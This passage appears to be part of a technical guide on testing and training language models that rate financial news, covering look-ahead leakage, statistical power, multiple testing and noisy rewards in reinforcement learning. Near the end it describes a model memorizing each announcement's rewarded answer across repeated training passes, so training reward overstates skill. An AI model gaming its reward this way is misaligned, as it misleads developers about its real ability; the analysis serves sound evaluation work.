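A model can score well by preferring a certain kind of stock. Suppose it calls the news good for every company with a beta of 1.5 and bad for every company with a beta of 0.5, whatever the news is. When the market rises 1%, the first group gains about 1.5% and the second about 0.5%. Subtracting the market's return leaves +0.5% and −0.5%, so the model still seems right about both groups. It would look skilled over a year in which the market mostly rises.

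Language models have preferences of this kind. Glasserman and Lin found that GPT-3.5 gave definite ratings mainly to large companies. In the period after its training data ended, the companies it rated good had an average market value of $46 billion and those it rated bad $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for the other companies in the news. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites later research in which models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent trends. Any of these preferences can be profitable for months at a time.

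One way to remove them is to compare each stock with its own average and with other stocks on the same day. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, did this with a regression:

$$R_{it} = a_i + d_t + b\,J_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here J is the model's rating of the news about company *i* on day *t* (+1 for good, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad), R is the company's return on the following day, and e is the remainder. The term aᵢ accounts for the company's average return, so the model gets no credit for always favoring a stock that did well over the whole period. The term dₜ accounts for whatever moved all stocks equally that day. The coefficient b is the difference in return associated with a one-point higher rating.

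Neither term fully removes the problem in the example above, because high-beta stocks gain more than others only on days when the market rises. Yan and colleagues therefore built a daily portfolio by buying the stocks with good ratings and selling those with bad ones. They then removed the part of its return that moved with five common factors. The average return was 0.73% a day before this adjustment and 0.72% after, so exposure to these factors explains almost none of the return.

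The five factors are the market, company size, the ratio of book value to market value, profitability and investment. They don't include recent price trends, so the adjustment can't rule out that the model simply favors recent winners. The developer can rule this out by comparing the model with a momentum baseline, which predicts that recent price trends will continue, on the same cases. The cases where the two disagree are the most informative, because the model can't be right there by following the trend.

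### Models that remember the outcome

A language model's training text may contain what happened after the news it is asked to judge. When a developer tests the model on an announcement from 2020, the model may answer from memory. This use of information from after the date of the judgment is called look-ahead leakage.

Glasserman and Lin illustrated the problem in 2023 with a headline announcing that Google would publish its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. The headline is neutral, but a model trained on later text might call it bad news because the results turned out to be poor. It might also call it good news because Google was generally doing well. Glasserman and Lin named this second influence the distraction effect.

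To measure the combined effect of leakage and distraction, Glasserman and Lin replaced the names of companies and products with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 rate the headlines again. If leakage were the main influence, hiding the names should have reduced profits during the period that the training data covered. Profits instead rose from 0.25% to 0.31% a day for a broad set of companies and from 0.11% to 0.14% for companies in the S&P 500. Only the S&P 500 increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. They concluded that distraction reduced profits more than leakage raised them. But their comparison measures only the net effect, so the leakage could still have been large.

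Later researchers tested memory directly. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters up to October 2023, when its training data ended. For quarters after that, it was right 40% of the time. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) used a similar instruction for other economic forecasts, and none of the models passed its main test.

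Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a correct forecast about the training period is equally consistent with skill and with memory, so no amount of data from that period is enough to measure how well the model forecasts. Memory can affect a forecast even if the model never saw the article it is judging. For example, a model that has learned about the 2008 financial crisis may read an optimistic 2007 article about housing as bad news.

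Asking the model what it remembers does not solve the problem. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts, such as share prices and inflation rates. Their accuracy score excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 76%, against about 27% by chance, but claimed knowledge of only 38%. Of the facts from its training period that it said it didn't know, it still got about 75% right. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

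### Does memory affect judgments of news?

A model could remember prices and still judge headlines only by their content. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested whether it does, using Llama-3.3-70B and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. They first gave the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the shares rose or fell that day. It could also answer "unknown". Their measure of memory is the total probability that the model assigns to the two directions:

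$$LAP = P_{up} + P_{down}$$

In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on a rise. In the whole sample, LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23% of cases. For 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP was below 0.0001 in every case.

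Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model's ratings of headlines, μ̂, predicted returns better where LAP was higher:

$$r = \beta_1 \hat\mu + \beta_2 LAP + \beta_3 (LAP \times \hat\mu)$$

A positive β₃ means that they did. On average, a rating one step better went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to that difference, or about a third.

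Another possible explanation is that the days a model remembers are often days of heavy news coverage, when news may matter more for any reader. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappeared in 2024, but LAP hardly varied that year, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Their more convincing result is that the remembered direction predicted returns without any headline.

LAP also counts confident wrong answers. Qian and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, although its responses still indicated knowledge of facts up to early 2023. Some of the apparent memory for those years may therefore be misplaced confidence.

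Leakage can be costly for systems that trade. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o in two half-year periods, one before the model's training data ended and one after. The market rose by about 13% in both, but the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Two half-years are a small sample, and profits from reading headlines were already shrinking by 2023, so leakage may not account for the whole decline. When Li and colleagues separately altered the news, prices and other inputs, 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same, which suggests the predictions depended only partly on the inputs.

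### Hiding names and dating the training data

Anonymizing the text is the easiest remedy, but models often recognize the company anyway. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Anonymizing also removes information that the model needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example that laying off 10,000 employees might be bad news about a struggling retailer but good news about a profitable technology company. They had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls from after its training data ended and estimate the chance of a credit downgrade. The original transcripts predicted downgrades better than the anonymized ones, even though the model could not have remembered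 the outcomes. A gap between the two versions therefore doesn't prove leakage.

Wu and colleagues also found that original headlines predicted returns better than anonymized ones, the opposite of what Glasserman and Lin found inside GPT-3.5's training period. Newer models may make better use of what they know about a company, though the two studies also used different data and different ways of hiding names.

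A more reliable remedy is to train models only on text from before a fixed date. Yan and colleagues trained twelve small models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and had each rate headlines from the following year. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283% higher. When the 2024 model rated headlines from all years, including those whose outcomes its training text could contain, the figure was 0.330%, about 17% more.

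The reported effect is much larger in a second test, where the difference between the two sets of ratings predicts returns by 0.264% per standard deviation. This figure probably overstates leakage, because even without leakage, two imperfect models would each pick up information that the other missed. Comparing two models that both predate the news would show how much of the effect arises without leakage.

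The results show that a model can predict returns from news without remembering the outcomes, but these models have only 1.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu (2026), extends the approach to 4 billion parameters. On standard tests, its models score within a few percentage points of similar models trained without date limits. Leading models are still far larger, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that leakage grows with model size, so the 17% figure may be too low for the models that developers most want to use.

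For those models, the best option is to use only events from after the training data ended, as Turtel and colleagues did. Developers' stated cutoffs seem to be a reasonable guide. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff, and Llama-3.3-70B's ended ten quarters earlier. The drawback is that each new model starts with few such events.

### Which of these errors shrink with more cases?

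Whether more data helps depends on whether the error is related to the judgment. Let j be the judgment, s the effect of the news and n everything else in the price move. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(j, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(j, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(j, n)$$

The developer observes the left side but wants to know the first term on the right. If the judgment is unrelated to n, the last term is zero on average and n only adds noise. Otherwise, the last term remains as bias.

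| Explanation | Usual type of error | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding news | Noise | Bias if companies tend to release certain kinds of news together |
| Anticipation | Bias, usually against a model that judges the news by its value to the business | Mostly noise if the model judges the surprise |
| Reverse causation | Bias in the model's favor | None if the return starts after publication and trends don't continue or reverse |
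| Shared exposure | Bias while the trend lasts | Partly cancels over many rising and falling markets |
| Look-ahead leakage | Bias in the model's favor | None if all the events come after the training data |

Extra cases help with shared exposure only if they come from different dates.

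## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from luck?

Noise remains after a developer has dealt with the biases. The number of independent cases needed to average it out depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems, recommends calculating this number before commissioning any test. The guide cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues, who found that many of the test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests, were too small to confirm the improvements researchers were reporting.

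### The sample size formula

Suppose a certain kind of news raises share prices by δ on average, and the noise in a single outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent outcomes has a standard error of σ/√n. The average is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

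The measured average varies around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a 1% effect against 2% daily noise takes about 32 events. With a single event, the price has to move by at least 3.92% to count as significant. That happens about 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected with no effect.

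The table applies the formula to the volatilities given earlier, treating all of the volatility as noise.

| Stocks | Daily noise | Power with one event (1% effect) | Events needed, 1% effect | Events needed, 0.5% effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest tenth, 1990–2002 | 1.4% | 11% | 16 | 62 |
| Example in the text | 2.0% | 8% | 32 | 126 |
| Brown and Warner's 1985 sample | 2.6% | 7% | 54 | 213 |
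| Average firm, 1990–2002 | 5.3% | 5% | 221 | 882 |
| Most volatile tenth, 1990–2002 | 11.8% | 5% | 1,093 | 4,372 |

The last column matters for models that make mistakes. If every announcement is worth either +1% or −1%, a model that reads three quarters of them correctly gains 1% on those and loses 1% on the rest, for an average of 0.5%. Telling its skill from luck therefore takes four times as many events as it would for a perfect judge.

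*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises estimating the noise from a small pilot and adding a margin. For share prices, the pilot should use days with news. If the standard deviation on those days is 1.2 to 1.5 times its normal level, as in several studies that Boehmer and colleagues cite, the test needs 1.4 to 2.3 times as many events as a pilot on ordinary days would indicate.

### Calm stocks, volatile stocks and long windows

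Kothari and Warner made similar calculations for event studies, mostly with a stricter target of 90% power, which raises the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.5. Detecting a 1% effect takes 21 stocks among the least volatile tenth of firms, while detecting even a 5% effect takes 60 among the most volatile tenth. They note that this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because fewer analysts may follow volatile firms and news about them may come as a bigger surprise.

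The length of the event window matters even more. With stocks of average volatility, a test on six stocks detects a 10% effect practically every time if the effect falls on one known day. If the same effect is spread over six months, a test on 200 stocks detects it only 65% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 278 stocks. This is because daily noise of 5.3% grows to about 59% over the roughly 126 trading days, nearly six times the effect.

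Kothari and Warner describe their figures as rough estimates. They assume that returns are independent and that all stocks in a sample are equally volatile. Independence is doubtful over six months, so the required sample is probably larger.

### From returns to judgments

Developers often report how often a model gets the direction right. If rises and falls are equally common, a model without skill is right 50% of the time, and each case is like a coin toss with a standard deviation of 0.5. Putting this into the formula gives

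$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

where p is the model's true accuracy. It takes about 780 cases to distinguish an accuracy of 55% from chance, 4,900 for 52% and 19,600 for 51%. (Ranking two skilled models usually takes more cases still, because the gap between them tends to be smaller than their distance from chance.)

For a correlation ρ between the judgments and the outcomes, the usual approximation is

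$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2 + 3$$

The logarithm converts the correlation to a scale on which its chance error approximately follows a bell curve. For a correlation of 0.50, the formula gives 29 cases, the same number as in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026).

If the judgments and the outcomes both follow bell curves centered on zero, the correlation also determines how often their directions agree:

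$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The next table compares the two ways of scoring using this relation. Its highest and lowest correlations, 0.41 and 0.03, come from FinSMART, a study relevant to the choice between price labels and expert labels.

| Correlation | Correct directions | Cases needed, using the correlation | Cases needed, using directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 63.4% | 45 | 107 |
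| 0.156 | 55% | 320 | 780 |
| 0.063 | 52% | 1,990 | 4,900 |
| 0.03 | 50.96% | 8,700 | 21,500 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.03 therefore takes almost 200 times as many cases as detecting one of 0.41. Scoring only directions takes about 2.4 times as many cases, because it ignores the size of the price move and the strength of the judgment. A developer who has a nine-level rating and an exact return should use both.

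A model's probability forecasts can be compared with a market price, which is a harder benchmark than chance. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had AI systems forecast real-world events that people bet on at the site Polymarket. They scored each forecast by subtracting its squared error from the market price's squared error. If the market price implies a 60% chance and the model forecasts 80%, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't.

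By one calculation, detecting an average edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. An edge of 0.02 is large. On each question, a model whose probabilities are exactly right has an expected edge equal to the square of the gap between its probability and the market's. To average 0.02, it would have to disagree with the market by about 14 percentage points on a typical question.

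### Outcomes that share a date

All these numbers refer to independent outcomes. Outcomes on the same day are often related, because a change in interest rates or oil prices moves many stocks at once. Subtracting the market's return removes only part of this. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

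N is the number of outcomes, and ρ is now the average correlation between any two of them. Kothari and Warner use the same relation to show that an ordinary test understates its standard error by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)ρ). They cite estimates of 0.02 to 0.03 for the correlation between companies' abnormal returns over a year. With 100 companies and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.73, the effective sample size is 34, and a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 26%.

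Adding companies helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.02, the effective sample size for a single period cannot exceed 1/0.02 = 50, even with thousands of companies.

Overlapping event windows cause a similar loss. If a developer measures a five-day return starting every day, Monday's window shares four of its five days with Tuesday's. Over a long period, five such windows contain about as much information as one non-overlapping window.

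Suppose a model rates 100 companies on each of 250 trading days, and the developer scores each rating by the company's return over the next five days. Because the five-day periods overlap, the 25,000 scored ratings are equivalent to only 5,000 ratings from separate periods. If different companies' returns in the same period have a correlation of 0.02, dividing by 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 leaves the equivalent of about 1,700 independent ratings. With 2% daily noise, a developer who treated all 25,000 ratings as independent would expect to detect an average effect of 0.08% over five days, but the smallest effect they could reliably detect is about 0.31%. A test that ignored the dependence would also show a significant effect for about 61% of models without skill, and half of those models would appear to be better than chance.

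This is the worst case, in which the model gives all the companies similar ratings and rarely changes them. The correlation that matters is between the scores, which depend on the ratings as well as the returns. If a model rates half the companies good and half bad, and the split is unrelated to industry or risk, a shock that moves all stocks together raises the scores for one half and lowers them for the other, so its effect largely cancels out.

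Kothari and Warner describe a simple way to account for same-day dependence without estimating ρ. The researcher combines all the stocks with an event into a portfolio and measures how much its return varies over time. That variation already reflects any correlation between the stocks. But the usual version gives a day with two announcements the same weight as a day with fifty, which wastes information. Fama's remedy is to give more weight to periods in which the average is more precise.

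### Asking the model again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a developer with only 32 events might ask about each one 20 times and collect 640 scored answers. These still contain only 32 outcomes. The variance of the average score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{event}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{nk}$$

Here n is the number of events and k is the number of answers per event. The first part comes from noise in the outcomes. The second comes from the model's inconsistency and is the only part that extra answers reduce.

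If the outcomes add 2% of noise and the model's inconsistency adds 1%, one answer for each of 32 events gives a standard error of 0.40%. Twenty answers per event reduce it to 0.36%, and more answers could not bring it below 0.35%. Treating all 640 answers as independent would give 0.09%, about a quarter of the true figure.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is right that extra responses can help an experiment detect a smaller difference, but for stock returns they soon stop helping. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) handles repeated answers correctly. The study ran each model three times, estimated the correlation between runs of the same model from the data, and used the effective sample size to calculate the uncertainty of its main proportions.

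### How many years of trading?

Studies that turn judgments into trades often report the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that difference:

$$S = \frac{\bar R - R_f}{\sigma}$$

The usual unit is a year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Since S is an effect divided by its noise, the sample size formula gives the number of years directly:

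$$T = \frac{7.85}{S^2}$$

It takes about 31 years to show that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is above zero, 8 years for a ratio of 1, 2 years for a ratio of 2 and nearly 11 months for a ratio of 3. A half-year test, like those in *Profit Mirage*, would reliably detect only a ratio of about 4 or higher.

Using daily instead of annual returns doesn't shorten the wait. It gives about 252 times as many observations, but the average return is 252 times smaller while the standard deviation is only about 16 times smaller, so telling skill from luck also takes about 252 times as many observations.

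Making more independent judgments does help, because it raises the Sharpe ratio. If a strategy makes B independent bets a year and its judgments have a correlation of ρ with the returns, its ratio is roughly ρ√B before trading costs. With a correlation of 0.03 and 5,000 bets a year, the ratio is 2.1, and detecting it takes about 1.7 years, or 8,700 bets, the same number as in the table of correlations.

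As with other scores based on returns, a developer should calculate the ratio after removing the market and other common factors.

### What low power does to results

When power is low, the effects a test detects are usually too large. In the single-event case above, the true effect is 1%, but only moves of 3.92% or more count as significant, so significant results overstate the effect about fourfold or more. The table shows how this changes as events are added.

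| Events | Power | Smallest significant average | Mean size of significant averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3.92% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 29% | 1.39% | 1.8% |
| 32 | 81% | 0.69% | 1.1% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 0.39% | 1.0% |

With one event, about one significant result in eleven even has the wrong sign.

In securities fraud cases, this exaggeration can raise the damages a company pays. Brav and Heaton argue in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that low power and confounding news together produce a sizable upward bias in the price effects that experts detect and in the damages based on them. They suggest that parties report the power of their event studies and that courts consider the bias.

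*Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) develops estimators that correct for this bias, based on the actual distribution of daily stock returns. As a simplified example, suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and an expert observes a statistically significant rise of 5%. A true effect of about 2% would produce significant rises that average 5%, so 2% is a more reasonable estimate than 5%.

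Low power also lets many frauds go undetected, which makes the expected penalty for fraud too small. Dove and colleagues found that the adjustment needed for proper deterrence is substantial but never equals the excess in damages in the detected cases.

A nonsignificant result is equally hard to interpret. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.16 across only six models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.70, and rightly calls the result inconclusive.

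One test in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of shared errors in AI forecasts, used 179 questions and had only 23% power to detect an effect as large as the one observed. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would give 80% power, which looks too low. The observed effect was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test would need about 1,300 questions to reach 80% power.

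### Is 5% the right threshold?

The 5% level is a convention. Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, argue that US courts took it from academic research without asking whether it suits a trial. Courts usually call it the 95% confidence level. In the Halliburton case, the court rejected evidence of a price effect that met the 90% level but not the 95% level. Some judges have been more flexible. One accepted that a result at 92% was weaker evidence but did not prove there was no effect. Fisch and Gelbach know of only two published securities opinions that discuss the tradeoff between false alarms and missed effects, and in one of them the court wrote that the rate of missed effects appeared "to be irrelevant here".

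They use a test that looks only for price falls, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations instead of 1.96. They calculate that if a disclosure lowers the share price by 3%, the test detects the fall 91% of the time for a stock with 1% daily noise, but only 26% of the time for a stock with 3% noise. (The median daily noise for US securities in 2015 was 1.6%.) For the test to detect a fall in the more volatile stock 80% of the time, the fall must be about 7.5%, or about $300 million at a company worth $4 billion.

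Fisch and Gelbach propose choosing the test's power first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission would decide how large a fraud the test should detect and how often, and that would set the significance threshold. Suppose it wants to detect half of all $50 million frauds at companies worth $5 billion. Such a fraud is worth 1% of the share price, so any fall of more than 1% would have to count as significant. The false-alarm rate would be 16% for a stock with 1% noise and 37% for one with 3% noise. At a company half that size with 1% noise, the rate would be about 2%, which is stricter than the current convention.

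Other scholars defend the 5% level. Macey and colleagues recommended it in 1991 because it is standard in finance research. Fox, Fox and Gilson think the courts chose it deliberately to balance the cost of fraud against the cost of lawsuits. Fisch and Gelbach doubt that the choice was deliberate, and the near absence of discussion in the court opinions supports their view.

However, changing the threshold doesn't add information. For the $5 billion company with 3% noise, a threshold that flags 50% of real $50 million frauds would also flag 37% of harmless disclosures. A positive result would raise the odds of fraud by a factor of only 1.35, which is hardly enough to decide a case.

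Courts have to work with the one event in dispute, but developers can usually wait for more. Developers can also set the threshold according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. When a developer is narrowing down a long list of models, a false-alarm rate of 20% may be acceptable because a later test can catch the mistakes, and it reduces the number of events needed by about 43%. The rate should be 5% or less when a developer is approving a model whose judgments no one will check.

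### Choosing the best of many models

A threshold of 5% applies to one test of one model. If a developer tests K models without skill, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one looks significantly better than chance is

$$1 - 0.975^K$$

A model without skill has a 0.975 probability of not appearing skilled, because only half of the 5% of false alarms are in its favor. The probability that at least one such model appears skilled is 40% for 20 models and 92% for 100. With 1,000 independent cases, the best of 20 such models gets the direction right about 53% of the time on average, and the best of 100 about 54%. If 100 strategies without skill trade for a year, the best has an average Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

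Different versions of one model count as attempts too, as do different prompts, event windows and ways of calculating the normal return. Trying three event windows with four ways of calculating the normal return gives 12 chances of a good result. These attempts are correlated, so the risk of a good result by luck is lower than for 12 independent tests, but still well above that of a single test.

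The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts, using 202 questions and four setups. Forecasts improved significantly in only one setup, with a p-value of 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 1.7% of the time. With four tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 1.25%, so this result would not pass.

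A stricter threshold makes it easier to miss real effects, as one of the two courts that discussed the tradeoff pointed out. The developer can restore the power to detect them by collecting more cases, and the number needed grows slowly with the number of models. Keeping 80% power for any one skilled model takes 1.9 times as many cases with 20 models as with one, and 2.4 times as many with 100. When the models make similar mistakes, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary.

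The alternative is to choose the best model on one set of events and test only that model on a later set. This removes the exaggeration that comes from picking a winner, and the second test can use the ordinary 5% level. Selection may explain part of the fall in Laya-Fin's correlation from 0.065 to 0.020, and a change in the market may explain the rest. The second set has to be large enough to detect the model's true skill, which is probably lower than its winning score. Detecting a correlation of 0.065 takes about 1,900 independent cases, while detecting one of 0.020 takes about 19,600.

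## What does noise in the reward do to the model being trained?

The noise that hides a model's skill in a test also enters every training update. Under certain conditions it does little harm, because luck pushes updates up as often as down and the effects should cancel over many updates. This standard argument is mathematically correct, but outcome-based training often breaks those conditions.

### The case for optimism

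Suppose a model reads an announcement and answers only "up" or "down". Its reward is the signed return, which is the abnormal return y if it says "up" and −y if it says "down". The model says "up" with probability p, and training changes p through a single adjustable number θ:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Training needs to know whether raising θ would raise the average reward. Policy gradient methods estimate this slope from sampled answers. They multiply each answer's reward by the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with θ, which is 1 − p for "up" and −p for "down". An "up" answer therefore contributes y(1 − p), and a "down" answer contributes (−y)(−p) = yp. Averaging over the two answers gives

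$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid y] = p\,y(1-p) + (1-p)\,y\,p = 2p(1-p)\,y$$

The return is the effect of the news plus noise, y = s + n. If the noise averages zero for announcements like this one, it drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = 2p(1-p)\,s$$

This is exactly the slope without noise. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) gives the general form of the estimator, which is also unbiased for full language models, even when the correct answer is random.

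The noise does make individual updates less reliable. If the model is undecided (p = 0.5), the news moves the price by 1% and the noise is 2%, an update based on one event has a 31% chance of going in the wrong direction. With 32 events of the same kind, the chance falls to 0.2%. For the average firm, with noise of 5.3%, the figures are 43% and 14%. In practice, a batch of 32 events contains many kinds of news. If it includes only one lawsuit, what the model learns about lawsuits from that batch depends on a single price move.

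### All rollouts for an event share its luck

Many methods make updates more reliable by sampling several answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt and subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This works well in mathematics, where the correct answer is fixed and rewards differ only because the model's answers differ.

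With real events, all rollouts in a group have the same realized outcome. If a share q of them say "up", the group's average reward is (2q − 1)y. The advantage is 2(1 − q)y for "up" and −2qy for "down", and the average update is

$$\bar g = 2q(1-q)\,y$$

Subtracting the average removes none of the outcome's noise, because the outcome still multiplies the whole update. Extra rollouts only bring q closer to p.

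The next table shows four ways to divide 256 rollouts between events and repeated answers. The figures are for an undecided model, with news worth 1% and noise of 2%.

| Events | Rollouts per event | Average update divided by its standard deviation | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 3.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 32 | 8 | 2.8 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 64 | 1.0 | 84% |

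More events are clearly better than more rollouts, but a developer can generate rollouts at will and has to wait for events.

Asking about the same event on several dates is a partial substitute for additional outcomes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to forecast 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. Using several forecast dates per event gave them 3,965 training cases. On later events, the model's squared error, summed over the possible answers, was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. The extra dates gave the model practice with different evidence but added no new outcomes, so a surprising result counted as a surprise on every date.

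### Repeated passes over the same events

Noise cancels only if the model keeps training on new outcomes. Developers often go through their training data several times, and each event has the same price move on every pass. The average update from an event is 2p(1 − p)(s + n) with n fixed, so the same noise pushes the model further in the same direction each time. Most announcements have unique wording, so a large model can learn to recognize each one and repeat whichever answer was rewarded before.

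Suppose announcements are worth either +1% or −1% and the noise is 2%. A perfect judge earns 1% per event on average. A model that has memorized every outcome earns 1.8% on the same events but may have no skill on new ones. A high training reward is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to read news.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes small neural networks that learned mostly correct answers from partly false labels before they began to memorize the false ones. After five passes through the data, the networks gave the correct answer for 96% of the falsely labeled examples when 20% of the labels were false, and for 83% when 80% were false. Accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth passes. It declined as the networks memorized the false labels, which they began to do around the tenth to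 twelfth passes.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), performance on correctly and incorrectly labeled examples improved together early in training, then diverged. Some models memorize faster than others: *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama learned false labels nearly as fast as correct ones.

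The point where memorization starts to do harm varies a lot. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over the results of biological experiments, and three of their four methods scored best on validation data after the fifteenth pass. A developer can look for this point by tracking the reward on later events not in the training data, but this check also needs a large sample when outcomes are noisy.

### Labels that are right 55% of the time

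Many outcome rewards use only the direction of the price move. Let r* be the reward the model deserves, +1 for a sound judgment and −1 for an unsound one, and suppose chance flips it with probability η. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-\eta)\,r^* - \eta\,r^* = (1-2\eta)\,r^*$$

The useful signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, while each label varies about as much as before. Averaging n labels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the number of events needed grows by

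$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

If labels are right 55% of the time, η is 0.45, so a tenth of the signal remains and training needs about 100 times as many events. The table applies the formula to the volatilities used earlier, for news worth 1%.

| Stocks | Labels that luck flips | Signal remaining | Events needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest tenth, 1990–2002 | 23.8% | 0.52 | 4 times |
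| Brown and Warner's 1985 sample | 35.0% | 0.30 | 11 times |
| Average firm, 1990–2002 | 42.5% | 0.15 | 44 times |
| Labels right 55% of the time | 45.0% | 0.10 | 100 times |
| Most volatile tenth, 1990–2002 | 46.6% | 0.07 | About 220 times |

Some checkers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the signal shrinks by

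$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with such a checker. It predicts that the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. With J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with J = 1. This calculation follows the average update, so it ignores random variation from the particular events in each batch. Keeping that variation as small as with J = 1 takes four times as many events.

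The prediction about final accuracy also depends on the training method. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained with this penalty on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

### GRPO discards the size of the return

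Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of the most common ways to train language models on checkable tasks. It subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division keeps updates at a similar size from one prompt to the next, which makes training more stable.

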